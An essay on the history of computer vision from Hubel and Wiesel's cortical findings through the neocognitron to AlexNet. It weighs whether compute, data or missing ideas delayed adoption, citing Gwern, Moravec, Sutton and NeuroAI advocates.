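# Computing power, data or ideas: what delayed the adoption of neuroscience findings in AI

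## The delay from the neocognitron to AlexNet and the explanations offered

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns a task by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Designers of these networks have borrowed ideas from neuroscience since the 1940s, and some of those ideas took decades to become useful. The standard example comes from vision. In 1962 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published a scheme of how cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to lines and edges. In *Neocognitron* (1980), Kunihiko Fukushima rebuilt that scheme as a neural network that could tell a few digits apart. In 2012 AlexNet, a far larger network with a similar layout, won the best-known contest in recognizing objects in photographs by a wide margin, and the present boom in artificial intelligence (AI)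 dates from that win.

Explanations of the delay fall into two groups. In the first, the design could not have worked much earlier because computers were too slow and collections of labelled pictures too small. In the second, people ignored the design or had not yet found another technique that it needed. Which explanation is right matters outside computer vision too, because there are only a few past cases from which to judge whether a new discovery about the brain could bring forward much more capable AI.

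### From visual cortex to neocognitron

Hubel and Wiesel used fine electrodes to record from single cells in the cortex of cats. They showed that a cell fires vigorously at a line of one particular slant and weakly, if at all, at other slants. *The Path to AI*, a set of lecture slides by François Fleuret, dates this demonstration of orientation selectivity to 1959. Hubel and Wiesel distinguished simple cells, which respond to their preferred line only at one place in the visual field, from complex cells, which also prefer one slant but keep responding when the line moves a little. They proposed that a complex cell collects signals from many simple cells that share a preferred slant and respond to neighbouring spots. Any one of these simple cells can activate the complex cell, so the line's exact position stops mattering. Further along they placed "hypercomplex" cells, with more elaborate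 preferences, forming a hierarchy in which higher cells detect more complicated features, respond to larger areas and depend less on exact position.

By 1980 physiologists already had evidence against this hierarchy in its original form. Fukushima mentioned one such finding, that some complex cells receive signals directly from the relay station between eye and cortex rather than through simple cells. He kept the hierarchy as a description of the main flow of information and extended it upward by guesswork, encouraged by reports of cells in monkeys that respond to a triangle or the silhouette of a hand almost regardless of where it appears. So the idea that AI eventually benefited from was a simplified and partly wrong account of the cortex.

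The neocognitron alternates two kinds of layer, and its input is a grid of 16 by 16 light detectors. The first layer contains S-cells, named for simple cells. Each S-cell takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 detectors and responds when the patch resembles a pattern it has learned. The S-cells form 24 sheets. All the cells in a sheet have identical connection strengths and differ only in the position of their patch, so each sheet detects a single feature across the whole image. The next layer contains C-cells, named for complex cells. Each C-cell takes input from a small group of S-cells within one sheet and responds strongly if at least one of them does, so the feature can shift slightly without changing the C-cell's output. This pair of layers repeats twice more, each time taking the previous C-cells as its input. The sheets shrink along the way, and each of the 24 cells in the last layer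 covers the entire image. In Fukushima's example of the letter A, cells in the first layers detect the peak and the other strokes, a cell higher up responds when these pieces are in roughly the right arrangement, and one final cell responds to an A anywhere on the grid.

The network learned from unlabeled digits. When a pattern appeared, S-cells that received input from about the same place competed, and the one with the strongest response won, with at most one winner per sheet. The program then strengthened the winner's connections in proportion to the signals arriving through them and copied the change to every other cell in the sheet. Sheets without a winner did not change, so they could still specialize in something else. The C-cells' connections never changed.

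Fukushima showed the neocognitron one specimen of each digit from 0 to 4, twenty times apiece and at random positions. Each digit then activated exactly one cell in the final layer, wherever it appeared, even with moderate distortion and some noise. The network also learned to separate X, Y, T and Z, which share strokes. It learned all ten digits only with carefully adjusted settings and skilful presentation, and small deviations spoiled the result. Fukushima attributed this to having too few sheets of cells, and had not tried more because the computer lacked the memory.

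That remark is the earliest sign that hardware held the idea back, but it is limited evidence. Multiplying out the layer sizes gives only about 29,000 separately adjustable connection strengths, so memory was very tight. However, the network had learned from one neat example per digit, and it was tested on a selection of distorted shapes, not scored for its error rate on a large body of handwriting. More memory would have allowed more sheets, but it is unclear whether a larger network with the same learning rule could have read real handwriting. Fukushima also saw the engineering uses himself, and the 1980 paper recommends the method to builders of pattern-reading machines and suggests it for speech as well.

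### The pieces that made AlexNet

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across a whole image and pools the results. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Networks* describes these networks as suited to any data with a grid-like layout, such as image pixels or regular readings over time. The neocognitron's copied S-cells are the filters and its C-cells do the pooling. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) therefore credits the basic architecture to Fukushima.

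The neocognitron lacked backpropagation, the learning method that nearly all later networks use. In backpropagation, a program compares the network's output with the right answer. Starting from the final layer and working back one layer at a time, it uses the chain rule of calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each connection's strength would have made the output better or worse. It then adjusts every connection slightly to improve the output, and these changes add up over thousands or millions of examples. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986, although Schmidhuber traces its first publication to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes. Their network had about 1,000 units and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Andrej Karpathy (2022),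 in *Deep Neural Nets*, considers it the earliest real-world application of a network trained from end to end with backpropagation.

Backpropagation compares a network's outputs with correct answers, so it needs a labelled dataset, in which people have attached the correct answer to each example. Fleuret lists MNIST, a 1998 collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, as one such dataset. ImageNet, published in 2009, was much larger, with 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li assembled it with a team first at Princeton and then at Stanford. According to *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, hired students would have needed more than 18 years to choose and label the images, while paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk took two years. From 2010, Li ran a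 yearly contest on a subset of about 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories.

The remaining piece was the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that Nvidia developed for video games. An ordinary processor does its calculations largely one after another, whereas a GPU has hundreds of small processors working at once. This suits neural networks because training them consists mostly of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Understanding AI describes training on GPUs as hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor, while Hinton, in an interview with Tom Mitchell for the series *Machine Learning*, recalled promising an audience in 2009 a speedup of about thirty times.

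AlexNet combined all of this. Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Hinton's in Toronto, built it with a fellow student, Ilya Sutskever, and trained it on two gaming GPUs. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable connection strengths. A document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 connection strengths, so AlexNet was a thousand times larger but only one layer deeper. It was about 2,000 times larger than the neocognitron. The contest allowed five guesses per picture and counted an error when none of them was the correct label. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up 26.2%.

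### How long the delay was

The lag of an idea is the number of years between its publication and its first clear practical success in AI. Both dates are open to argument. The lag for the neuroscience starts in 1962, with research on the visual cortex. The lag for the network design starts with the neocognitron in 1980 (or 1979, the year Schmidhuber gives). AlexNet's combination of convolution and backpropagation dates from 1989.

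The end of the delay is usually dated to 2012, but AlexNet was not the first convolutional network to win a vision contest on GPUs. Schmidhuber points to DanNet, which won contests in reading Chinese handwriting in May 2011 and in recognizing traffic signs that August. Schmidhuber led the group that built DanNet and admits that this could look like a conflict of interest. But the contest dates are specific, and they move the end of the delay by only a year.

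| Idea dated from | Years to DanNet (2011) | Years to AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Hubel and Wiesel's scheme of the cortex, 1962 | 49 | 50 |
| The neocognitron, 1980 | 31 | 32 |
| Convolution joined to backpropagation, 1989 | 22 | 23 |

The choice of starting date matters much more, because the causes of delay seem to differ between periods. Hubel and Wiesel's cortical scheme was in print for 18 years before the neocognitron appeared in 1980, and several people built pattern-recognizing networks in that time. Fukushima noted that most of these networks, including his own 1975 cognitron, were badly affected by shifts in a pattern's position. Hubel and Wiesel's account of complex cells already contained the remedy. Small computers may have discouraged people from trying it, but the delay seems to have come at least partly from not seeing how the finding could be used. By 1989 the design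 was nearly complete. Understanding AI finds few architectural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s, which leaves scale and training methods to explain the 23 years before AlexNet.

By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques, and according to a journalist's account quoted in Understanding AI, the networks at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. If that counts as the first clear practical success, the lag from the neocognitron shrinks to about 15 years and the lag from 1989 to perhaps six. The same idea then succeeded early on small images of digits and much later on large photographs of many kinds of objects. A difference in the computing power and data that the two tasks need would produce this pattern, and so would a difference in how hard small and large networks are to train.

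### Readiness and insight

The readiness view is that lags end when data become available and ordinary research groups can afford the necessary computing power, so earlier or wider knowledge of the idea would have changed little. The insight view is that lags last because ideas spread slowly or have not yet been found, so faster discovery or uptake would have brought success earlier.

The readiness view and the insight view are both claims about what would have happened under different conditions, so neither can be tested directly. If every vision laboratory had read and believed the neocognitron paper in 1981, the readiness view implies that they would still have failed to recognize objects in photographs until about 2012, while the insight view implies that they would have succeeded years sooner. If cheap GPUs and a collection like ImageNet had been available in 1995, a strong believer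 in readiness would expect AlexNet shortly afterwards. A strong believer in insight would expect the hardware and data to go largely unused, at least for neural networks, until people accepted the idea or found what was missing from it.

The readiness view is common. According to a writer in MIT Technology Review, another 26 years passed after the 1986 work on backpropagation before increasing computing power "made good on the discovery". Understanding AI argues that LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s, because no chip came near a 2012 GPU and, even with a supercomputer, gathering the images would have cost a fortune before web search and crowdsourcing. This argument is persuasive about the early 1990s but does not explain the delay in 2003 or 2007, and a delay of five or ten years after the equipment became affordable would be enough to interest a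 defender of the insight view. Looking back with Mitchell, Hinton said that researchers in the 1980s had in effect solved the problem and "just needed more data and more compute", but had not realized that this was the main obstacle. Hinton knows the period as well as anyone, but as a lifelong advocate of neural networks he has some reason to prefer a story in which the method was right all along.

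The insight view covers two situations. The first is slow spread, in which an idea is in print but the people who could use it do not know it or do not believe it. Schmidhuber insists that the recent successes would have been impossible without better hardware, but he also writes that backpropagation took four decades to become widely accepted as a way of training deep networks. Hinton gave a smaller example when he told Mitchell that LeCun saw that a convolutional network could win the ImageNet contest and tried to interest students and postdocs in entering, but all of them declined. The data and GPUs were available by then. However, the contest only began in 2010, so this kind of reluctance can explain at most a year or two of the 32-year delay.

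In the second situation, the missing piece is an idea. Everyone relevant knows the published design, but it fails because it needs something nobody has thought of. Better communication would not help, but more research might, and so might more neuroscience if the missing part is something that brains do.

Data fit only partly on the readiness side of the definition. Web images and crowdsourcing made ImageNet possible, but someone also had to think it was worth building. Understanding AI quotes a mentor who told Li in 2007 that the project took the idea "way too far", and Li recalling that people "did not believe in data" before ImageNet. If laboratories had expected large networks to work, they might have paid for large datasets earlier, and the lack of data would then be a result of slow spread.

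Both views could also be wrong. If recognizing photographs required fast chips, a large dataset and good training methods, and all three were not available until around 2010, then giving the researchers of 1995 just one of them would have changed almost nothing. It is more useful to ask how many of the 32 years each factor accounts for.

### The training recipe

The training recipe, the set of practical methods that make a deep network learn, is hard to assign to either side. It includes the initial weights (the connection strengths before training), the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output) and the optimizer, which sets how much each weight changes at each step. It also includes regularization, which stops a network from merely memorizing its examples, and data augmentation, which creates extra examples by shifting, flipping or recolouring existing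 ones.

In the University of Waterloo slides, Hinton lists four things that had gone wrong with earlier networks: labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the initial weights "in a stupid way", and they used the wrong activation function. In the later conversation with Mitchell, he called the last two, which concern method rather than data or computing power, "other little problems". He also estimated that dropout, a form of regularization that switches off random units during training, improved AlexNet by about one percentage point.

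Other parts of the training method mattered more. According to a page of the AlexNet paper that Fleuret reproduces, random cropping and mirroring multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were highly similar, and without this the network overfitted so badly that a much smaller one would have been necessary. Even ImageNet was therefore too small for a network of that size without data augmentation, which needs hardly any computing power.

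Defenders of the insight view will say that such tricks are ideas and that nothing physical prevented anyone from writing them down in 1990. Their best example is the activation function. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Schmidhuber traces these to a 1969 paper by Fukushima, and the S-cells in Fukushima's neocognitron use the same rule, so it was available to readers of the 1980 paper 32 years before AlexNet. Defenders of the readiness view can reply that the paper gave no hint of the rule's value for backpropagation, which the neocognitron did not use. People find out which rules work by training many networks, most of which fail, and they can do that only when training is fast. Some tricks also have no visible benefit until networks are large. On this account, the recipe came late because computers were slow.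 Both arguments are reasonable, so it is better to treat the recipe as a third factor and ask separately how much it contributed and how much computing power people needed to find it.

The reason for the delay affects how much neuroscience could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. If progress depends on hardware being ready, a discovery about the brain speeds up AI only once research groups can afford suitable hardware, and learning of it before then gains nothing. If the main cause was that findings spread slowly, neuroscience journals may already contain useful ones, and reading them would be the cheapest way to speed up AI. If ideas were missing, faster experiments on brains could bring AGI forward directly, provided that the missing ideas can be found in the brain. Each of these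 forecasts is less certain because a finding about the cortex does not show how to train a network based on it. Hubel and Wiesel's findings did not, and the learning rule that Fukushima supplied was not the one that AlexNet used.

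## Arguments about what limits an idea's adoption

Both sides of the dispute accept that a success like AlexNet's needed several things at once. They differ over which of them arrived last, and a simple model makes that difference precise:

success date = the latest of (idea published + time to spread; compute affordable; data available) + engineering time

"Affordable" again means affordable to an ordinary research group. Engineering time is how long a team takes to build a working system once it has everything it needs. The last ingredient is the condition that is met latest. It alone determines the date, however much earlier the other conditions were met.

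### Why an earlier idea may change nothing

Suppose, with invented dates, that someone publishes an idea in 1980 and the people who could use it take ten years to hear of it and believe it. Computing power becomes affordable in 2008, and a large enough dataset appears in 2009. A team then needs three years to build the system, so it succeeds in 2012. The table shows how that date changes if some of these events happen ten years earlier.

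| What comes ten years earlier | Idea has spread | Compute affordable | Data available | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1990 | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
| The idea | 1980 | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
| Compute | 1990 | 1998 | 2009 | 2012 |
| Data | 1990 | 2008 | 1999 | 2011 |
| Compute and data | 1990 | 1998 | 1999 | 2002 |

If hardware determines when an idea is adopted, publishing it earlier only lengthens the lag. An idea published in 1980 and adopted in 2012 has a lag of 32 years. If it had been published in 1970, it would still have been adopted in 2012, after a lag of 42 years. The ideas with the longest lags would then be the ones people had earliest, so a long lag is poor evidence that people were slow to adopt an idea.

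The result changes when the idea is the last ingredient to arrive. If compute becomes affordable in 2000, data becomes available in 2001, and an idea published in 2000 spreads by 2010, success comes in 2013. If the idea is instead published in 1990 and spreads by 2000, success comes in 2004. The gain is nine years rather than ten because the data is still not available until 2001.

Cheap computers alone also gain nothing, as the third row shows, so imagining one change at a time makes almost every condition look unimportant. This can mislead both sides. The label "idea published" can also mislead, because AlexNet combined many ideas and the date that matters is that of the latest one it needed. The neocognitron's date of 1980 is of little use if an essential part of the training recipe appeared in 2005.

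### How ideas and computing power replace each other

The formula treats a method's need for compute as fixed, but a better method can need less. If a new technique halves the requirement, the computation becomes feasible one doubling of computer power earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. A technique that cuts the requirement a hundredfold saves between six and seven doublings, or about 13 years at the first rate, ten at the second and seven at the third.

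Convolution reduces the computing power that machine vision needs. A network without it has to learn from examples that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his 2019 blog post *A Better Lesson*, estimates that learning this would increase the computation needed by "many orders of magnitude". He offers no calculation, but at the 1980s rate of improvement, hardware would have taken about a decade to make up even two orders of magnitude. So Hubel and Wiesel's finding may have brought machine vision forward by years even if hardware was the last thing needed, because without the finding the hardware would have had to be far more powerful.

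Progress in training methods also depends on compute, because researchers need it to run experiments. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered what would happen if their employers suddenly had 900 times as much research labour. They expected a shortage of compute for experiments to hold progress back, since finding a better algorithm often takes runs that use a lot of compute.

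Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, the percentage by which a firm raises its research compute per employee when pay rises by one per cent relative to the price of compute. A value above one means that researchers and compute replace each other easily, while a value near zero means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra machines. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they got 2.58 when they measured compute as raw computing power. When they instead measured it as the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

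The two estimates are about as far apart as they could be. The second is also shaky, because Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, which holds the number of large experiments constant. The estimates identify the quantity in dispute, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, but cannot settle what limited a university group in 1995. If the elasticity was high, more or cleverer researchers could have found the training recipe on the computers they had, but if it was near zero, extra researchers would have had to wait for computer time.

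### Gwern's trap

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the fullest argument that ideas would have had to wait. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for a newsletter looking back on 2019, he asks why nearly everyone, himself included, had ignored neural networks.

He argues that researchers faced a Catch-22. With the right techniques, they could have built impressive demonstrations on existing supercomputers years earlier, and the demonstrations would have justified the expense. But they could find those techniques only by running many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers, and nobody funds a long series of failures without a reason to expect success. The search had to wait until runs were cheap enough for a group with almost no funding to fail repeatedly. Once found, the techniques justified building large datasets, and then larger networks.

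Gwern then explains why nobody predicted this. While computers are weak and data are scarce, researchers can always do better by writing human knowledge into the program, which he calls the "sweet shortcut". The shortcut helps most in the designs that gain least from more compute, but researchers can't observe this because they lack the compute to test the designs at a larger size. A general method that has to learn everything therefore looks worst early on.

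The two parts combine into what he calls an "epistemic trap". Neural networks perform worse than hand-built systems, so they attract little research and continue to look useless. Forecasts that they will work on future computers sound like wishful thinking. Meanwhile, hardware keeps getting cheaper, and unused potential builds up until a single GPU is enough to run experiments and beat the best existing systems, which quickly settles the argument.

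Gwern concludes that the trap is inherent in the approach: "There is no alternate history where connectionism somehow wins the day in the ..." (connectionism is an older name for neural-network research). Having convolution in the 1970s would have sped things up only a little. Backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference because there was hardly anything to apply it to. Residual networks, which add shortcuts around layers so that very deep networks can learn, appeared in the 1980s by his account but had no effect until researchers reinvented them in 2015.

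Much of this is persuasive, and it offers a mechanism for the training recipe's awkward position between the two views. But the argument supports the readiness view less cleanly than its conclusion suggests. Gwern writes that if researchers had known what they were doing from the start, capabilities would have risen gradually from the 1980s. On that account, they lacked knowledge, and cheap compute mattered because it let them get it. Anyone with another way of getting it could have escaped the trap. His counterfactuals also change one idea at a time, and the table above shows how little that test can reveal. Giving the researchers of 1990 the entire recipe is a different experiment, and he does not claim that it would have failed.

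### Two parallel arguments, from Moravec and Sutton

Moravec had made the economic half of the case two decades earlier. He argued that AI improves at the pace at which AI researchers get faster machines. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second).

Funding explains why the computing power available to each AI researcher stayed flat for decades. In the 1950s a few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. In the 1960s they had medium-sized ones costing a few million dollars, and in the 1970s they used ageing equipment. By the early 1980s many groups had bought machines at $100,000 each, by the middle of the decade individual researchers had workstations at about $10,000, and in 1990 a $1,000 personal computer did the same work. As prices fell, more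 people got computers, but the computers got no faster. Power per researcher began to climb only when the price could fall no further, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

Chess was the visible exception, because its prestige led IBM, AT&T, Cray and others to lend their best machines. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with chess hardware that Moravec rated at 3 million MIPS. He did not expect companies to lend such machines for AI in general. He wrote that supercomputers were for physics and that "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable". He forecast that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power in the 2020s.

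*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) treats Moravec as vindicated and points out that AlexNet's two GPUs had a list price of $500 each. But Moravec was only partly right. In the same year as his forecast, he wrote that control and learning systems more specialized than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots". He was about right on when the hardware would arrive but preferred the wrong kind of program to run on it, as Gwern's trap would lead one to expect.

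In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training programs through rewards), argues that general methods that make use of more computing power have always won in the end. He says researchers build in human knowledge instead because it helps over the length of one project, when computing power hardly changes. Later the gains level off. Chess programs that encoded human strategy lost to programs that relied on massive search, and the same thing happened in the board game Go twenty years later.

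Rich Sutton's speech recognition example in "The Bitter Lesson" fits badly with Gwern's version of the argument, in which general methods are at a disadvantage at small scale. In a 1970s contest funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods that did much more computing beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. The more general method won early, on the computers of the day. The disadvantage of general methods at small scale is therefore a tendency, and its strength varies with the problem.

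Sutton also calls it a waste of effort to build systems that work the way researchers think their own minds work. That criticism applies to introspection, not to neuroscience findings such as recordings from single cells in a cat. He says the human design left in modern vision systems is "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". The surviving design came from research on the cortex. Brooks replies that convolution is itself human design, and that the work of building in knowledge has moved to choosing architectures and preparing training sets.

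### The case that AI neglected neuroscience

Advocates of closer ties between the two fields, under the name NeuroAI, treat that survival as typical. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue that the space of possible designs for a generally intelligent machine is vast, that very few of them work, and that the brain is the only proof that any do. The four, all then at the AI company DeepMind, list many past influences of neuroscience on AI. These include the filtering and pooling in convolutional networks, and dropout, which they connect to the randomness with which real neurons fire. They also trace one of the central techniques of reinforcement learning to experiments on conditioning in animals.

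The most specific example Hassabis and colleagues give is experience replay. DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games stored its past moves and learned from them again later. They trace this to theories of how the hippocampus, which records new events quickly, works with the slower-learning cortex. They cite a 1995 statement of the theory and the 2015 game-playing program, a lag of 20 years. Here too, the compute needed to train a large network on raw video became available only near the end of that period.

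Their argument is relevant to Gwern's because they also propose using neuroscience to check ideas that already exist in AI. If an algorithm performs poorly but biologists find that it is central to how the brain works, they argue, more engineering effort on it is likely to be worthwhile. The researchers Gwern describes were stuck because they had plenty of ideas but could not tell the good ones from the bad without using a lot of compute. Evidence from the brain might have let them do some of this sorting without compute, instead of through failed runs.

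The history of computer vision gives mixed support to the idea that evidence from the brain can show which AI methods are worth pursuing. That evidence supported convolution from the beginning, but most of the field was unmoved. It would also have steered people away from backpropagation, which many researchers considered biologically implausible for years. Hassabis and colleagues explain that backpropagation seemed to need feedback connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, which mammalian brains do not have, and information from many layers away, whereas synapses seem to change mostly in response to local signals. They report recent work that weakens both objections, but a funder in 1995 who relied on neuroscience would have backed convolution and rejected backpropagation, and AlexNet later used both. They also concede that neuroscience has rarely provided a finished solution and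 has mostly suggested questions and first leads.

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), a manifesto by 27 researchers including LeCun, attributes the delay to training. Neuroscientists train to improve health or to understand the brain, and few of them also know engineering, which the paper says "might explain" the decades between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and the use of convolutional networks. It offers no evidence for this, and the explanation fits the 18 years before the neocognitron much better than the years after 1989, when nobody needed to read physiology to use the design. If hardware or data was the last thing missing, better communication in the 1960s would have lengthened the lag between the design and its widespread use without ending it sooner.

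Zador and colleagues also complain that when neuroscience does guide AI, the findings are often decades old. Subutai Ahmad made the point more bluntly in Fortune in 2023, under a headline that described current AI as based on the neuroscience of the 1950s and 1960s. He wrote that almost none of the neuroscience breakthroughs of the past 20 to 30 years had reached AI systems. He blamed a difference of culture, in which a neuroscience finding can take two or three years of recording and the resulting paper is often incomprehensible to an AI engineer. Ahmad runs Numenta, a company that sells brain-inspired AI methods, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

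Even if he is right about the facts, they support the insight view less than he thinks. If hardware delays adoption by 30 or 50 years, we would not expect findings from the 1990s to have paid off by 2023 either. The newer findings may also contain little that an engineer can use. But hardware cannot explain the delay indefinitely. Laboratories now have far more compute than in 2012, so any finding that needed only a modern computer should by now have worked for whoever tried it. If a brain-derived method gave a large gain on today's machines decades after its publication, that would be good evidence that people had overlooked it.

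Advocates of using neuroscience in AI also treat computing power as important. Zador and colleagues want a shared computing platform on the scale of a particle accelerator, because testing brain-inspired designs takes many runs. In a companion article, *AI and Neuroscience*, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) list faster processors among the accepted causes of recent progress and present neuroscience as an overlooked cause.

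### Could an early bet on supercomputers have worked?

Gwern grants that the supercomputers existed, so his argument allows that a government or a rich company could have escaped the trap by paying for the failed attempts that ordinary groups could not afford.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec why, if progress follows the power of each researcher's computer, the field should not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec answered that AI had never had the money, and that pooling everything spent on it over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer. Giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have multiplied their power by a hundred and put them about seven years ahead, but he thought the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's own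 logic, the field would still gain overall.

In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers each earn $100,000 a year and use a 100 MIPS workstation that also costs $100,000 a year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year.

| Researchers kept | Compute for each, in workstations | Year in which hardware suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
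| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Firing 99% of the field would gain six years, but only if ten people could make every discovery that a thousand would have made in twenty years. Moravec doubted that they could, because many contributions depend on luck and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the example left out what mattered: how many trials the work needs, what each one costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

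Hanson's objection applies to Gwern as well. A group with a hundred times the usual budget can train either one network a hundred times larger than its rivals can, or a hundred networks of the usual size. If finding the recipe took hundreds of failures at full size, the group would have spent most of its early budget on failures and gained little lead. Betting early makes much more sense if small experiments predict the results of large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the full size makes a research budget go a thousand times further. Gwern's "sweet shortcut" amounts to a claim that small runs give misleading results. That is plausible when comparing neural networks with hand-built rivals, but much less obvious when comparing neural networks with different initial weights or activation functions.

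Some early bets on parallel computers went badly for reasons that had little to do with neural networks. Several AI laboratories received a CM-2, a machine with thousands of tiny processors in a grid. Moravec spent part of a 1992 sabbatical fitting a robot-mapping program onto one in half a dozen ways, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop computer gave 20. Communication between the processors was too slow for programs that did not fit a grid neatly. A convolutional network applied to an image does fit a grid, so it might have fared better. This would be a small example of what the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware.

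Persuading someone to pay for a large neural network was probably harder than finding a machine to run it. Chess had sponsors because its progress was visible. Programs went from beginner level in 1956 to world champion in 1997, and a company could see how much the next machine would improve them. Gwern cannot recall a comparable graph for neural networks. That seems right for the 1970s, and his claim that neural networks would not have won in that decade in any alternate history is hard to dispute. The argument is weaker for the late 1990s, when banks were already reading cheques with LeCun's networks and a sponsor could have asked what a network a thousand times larger would do. The sponsor would also have had to pay for the labelled pictures. How many years such an investment could have saved depends on what the old supercomputers could do and what they cost.

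A lack of belief in an idea can also limit its adoption. In an interview that Gwern quotes, Sutskever recalls that the ideas "were all there" but that large amounts of labelled data and compute were missing. He adds a third requirement, the conviction that combining them would work. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times larger than any before it. Gwern thought that year that the limit was "less hardware than human", and complained that firms with ample money and machines did not believe in GPT-3's approach enough to copy it. Five months after the announcement, none had come close. Such disbelief does slow adoption, but after a public demonstration it held rivals back for months or a few years, a small fraction of the time between the neocognitron and AlexNet.

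## The historical record from 1980 to 2012

If the neocognitron was held back because the idea spread slowly, many people who could have used Fukushima's design must have been unaware of it or unconvinced by it. Papers, lecture slides and recollections from the three decades before AlexNet contain few signs that people were unaware of the design, but plenty that they were unconvinced, sometimes for good reasons.

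### Who took the design up

Engineers interested in pattern recognition had several chances to come across the neocognitron. Fukushima described it in Japanese in 1979, presented it in English that August at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tokyo, and published the full account in an English-language journal in 1980. He kept writing about it through the 1980s, including a March 1988 article in *Computer*, the magazine of the IEEE Computer Society.

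Once backpropagation became popular in 1986, researchers almost immediately used it to train networks with shared filters. Schmidhuber credits Alex Waibel with doing so first, in 1987, in a speech network that applied the same small filters at every moment of a recording. In 1988 Wei Zhang and colleagues trained a simplified neocognitron by backpropagation to recognize characters, and in 1989 LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories used a similar method to read handwritten zip codes. Since three groups used shared filters within three years, the idea cannot have been very hard to find in print or to think of.

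It is less clear how much these groups owed to Fukushima. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes its alternating filtering and averaging layers as "reminiscent of the Neocognitron architecture" and cites a 1982 paper by Fukushima and a co-author, but prefers backpropagation to his unsupervised learning. The group therefore knew the neocognitron, but they claim only a resemblance to it, and they cite Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams for the shared weights. LeCun later gave neuroscience more credit. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010), a survey published two years before AlexNet, traces the idea to Hubel and Wiesel's work of 1962, names the whole family "Multi-Stage Hubel-Wiesel Architectures" and lists the neocognitron as the first member simulated on a computer. Citations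 can't settle whether the Bell Labs group would have reached the same design without the neuroscience.

By 2012 the influence of neuroscience on convolutional networks was no longer visible. Schmidhuber (2021) complains that the AlexNet paper does not cite Fukushima for either the architecture or the rectified linear units. Presumably Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had learned about convolutional networks from LeCun's papers and did not need to read earlier work.

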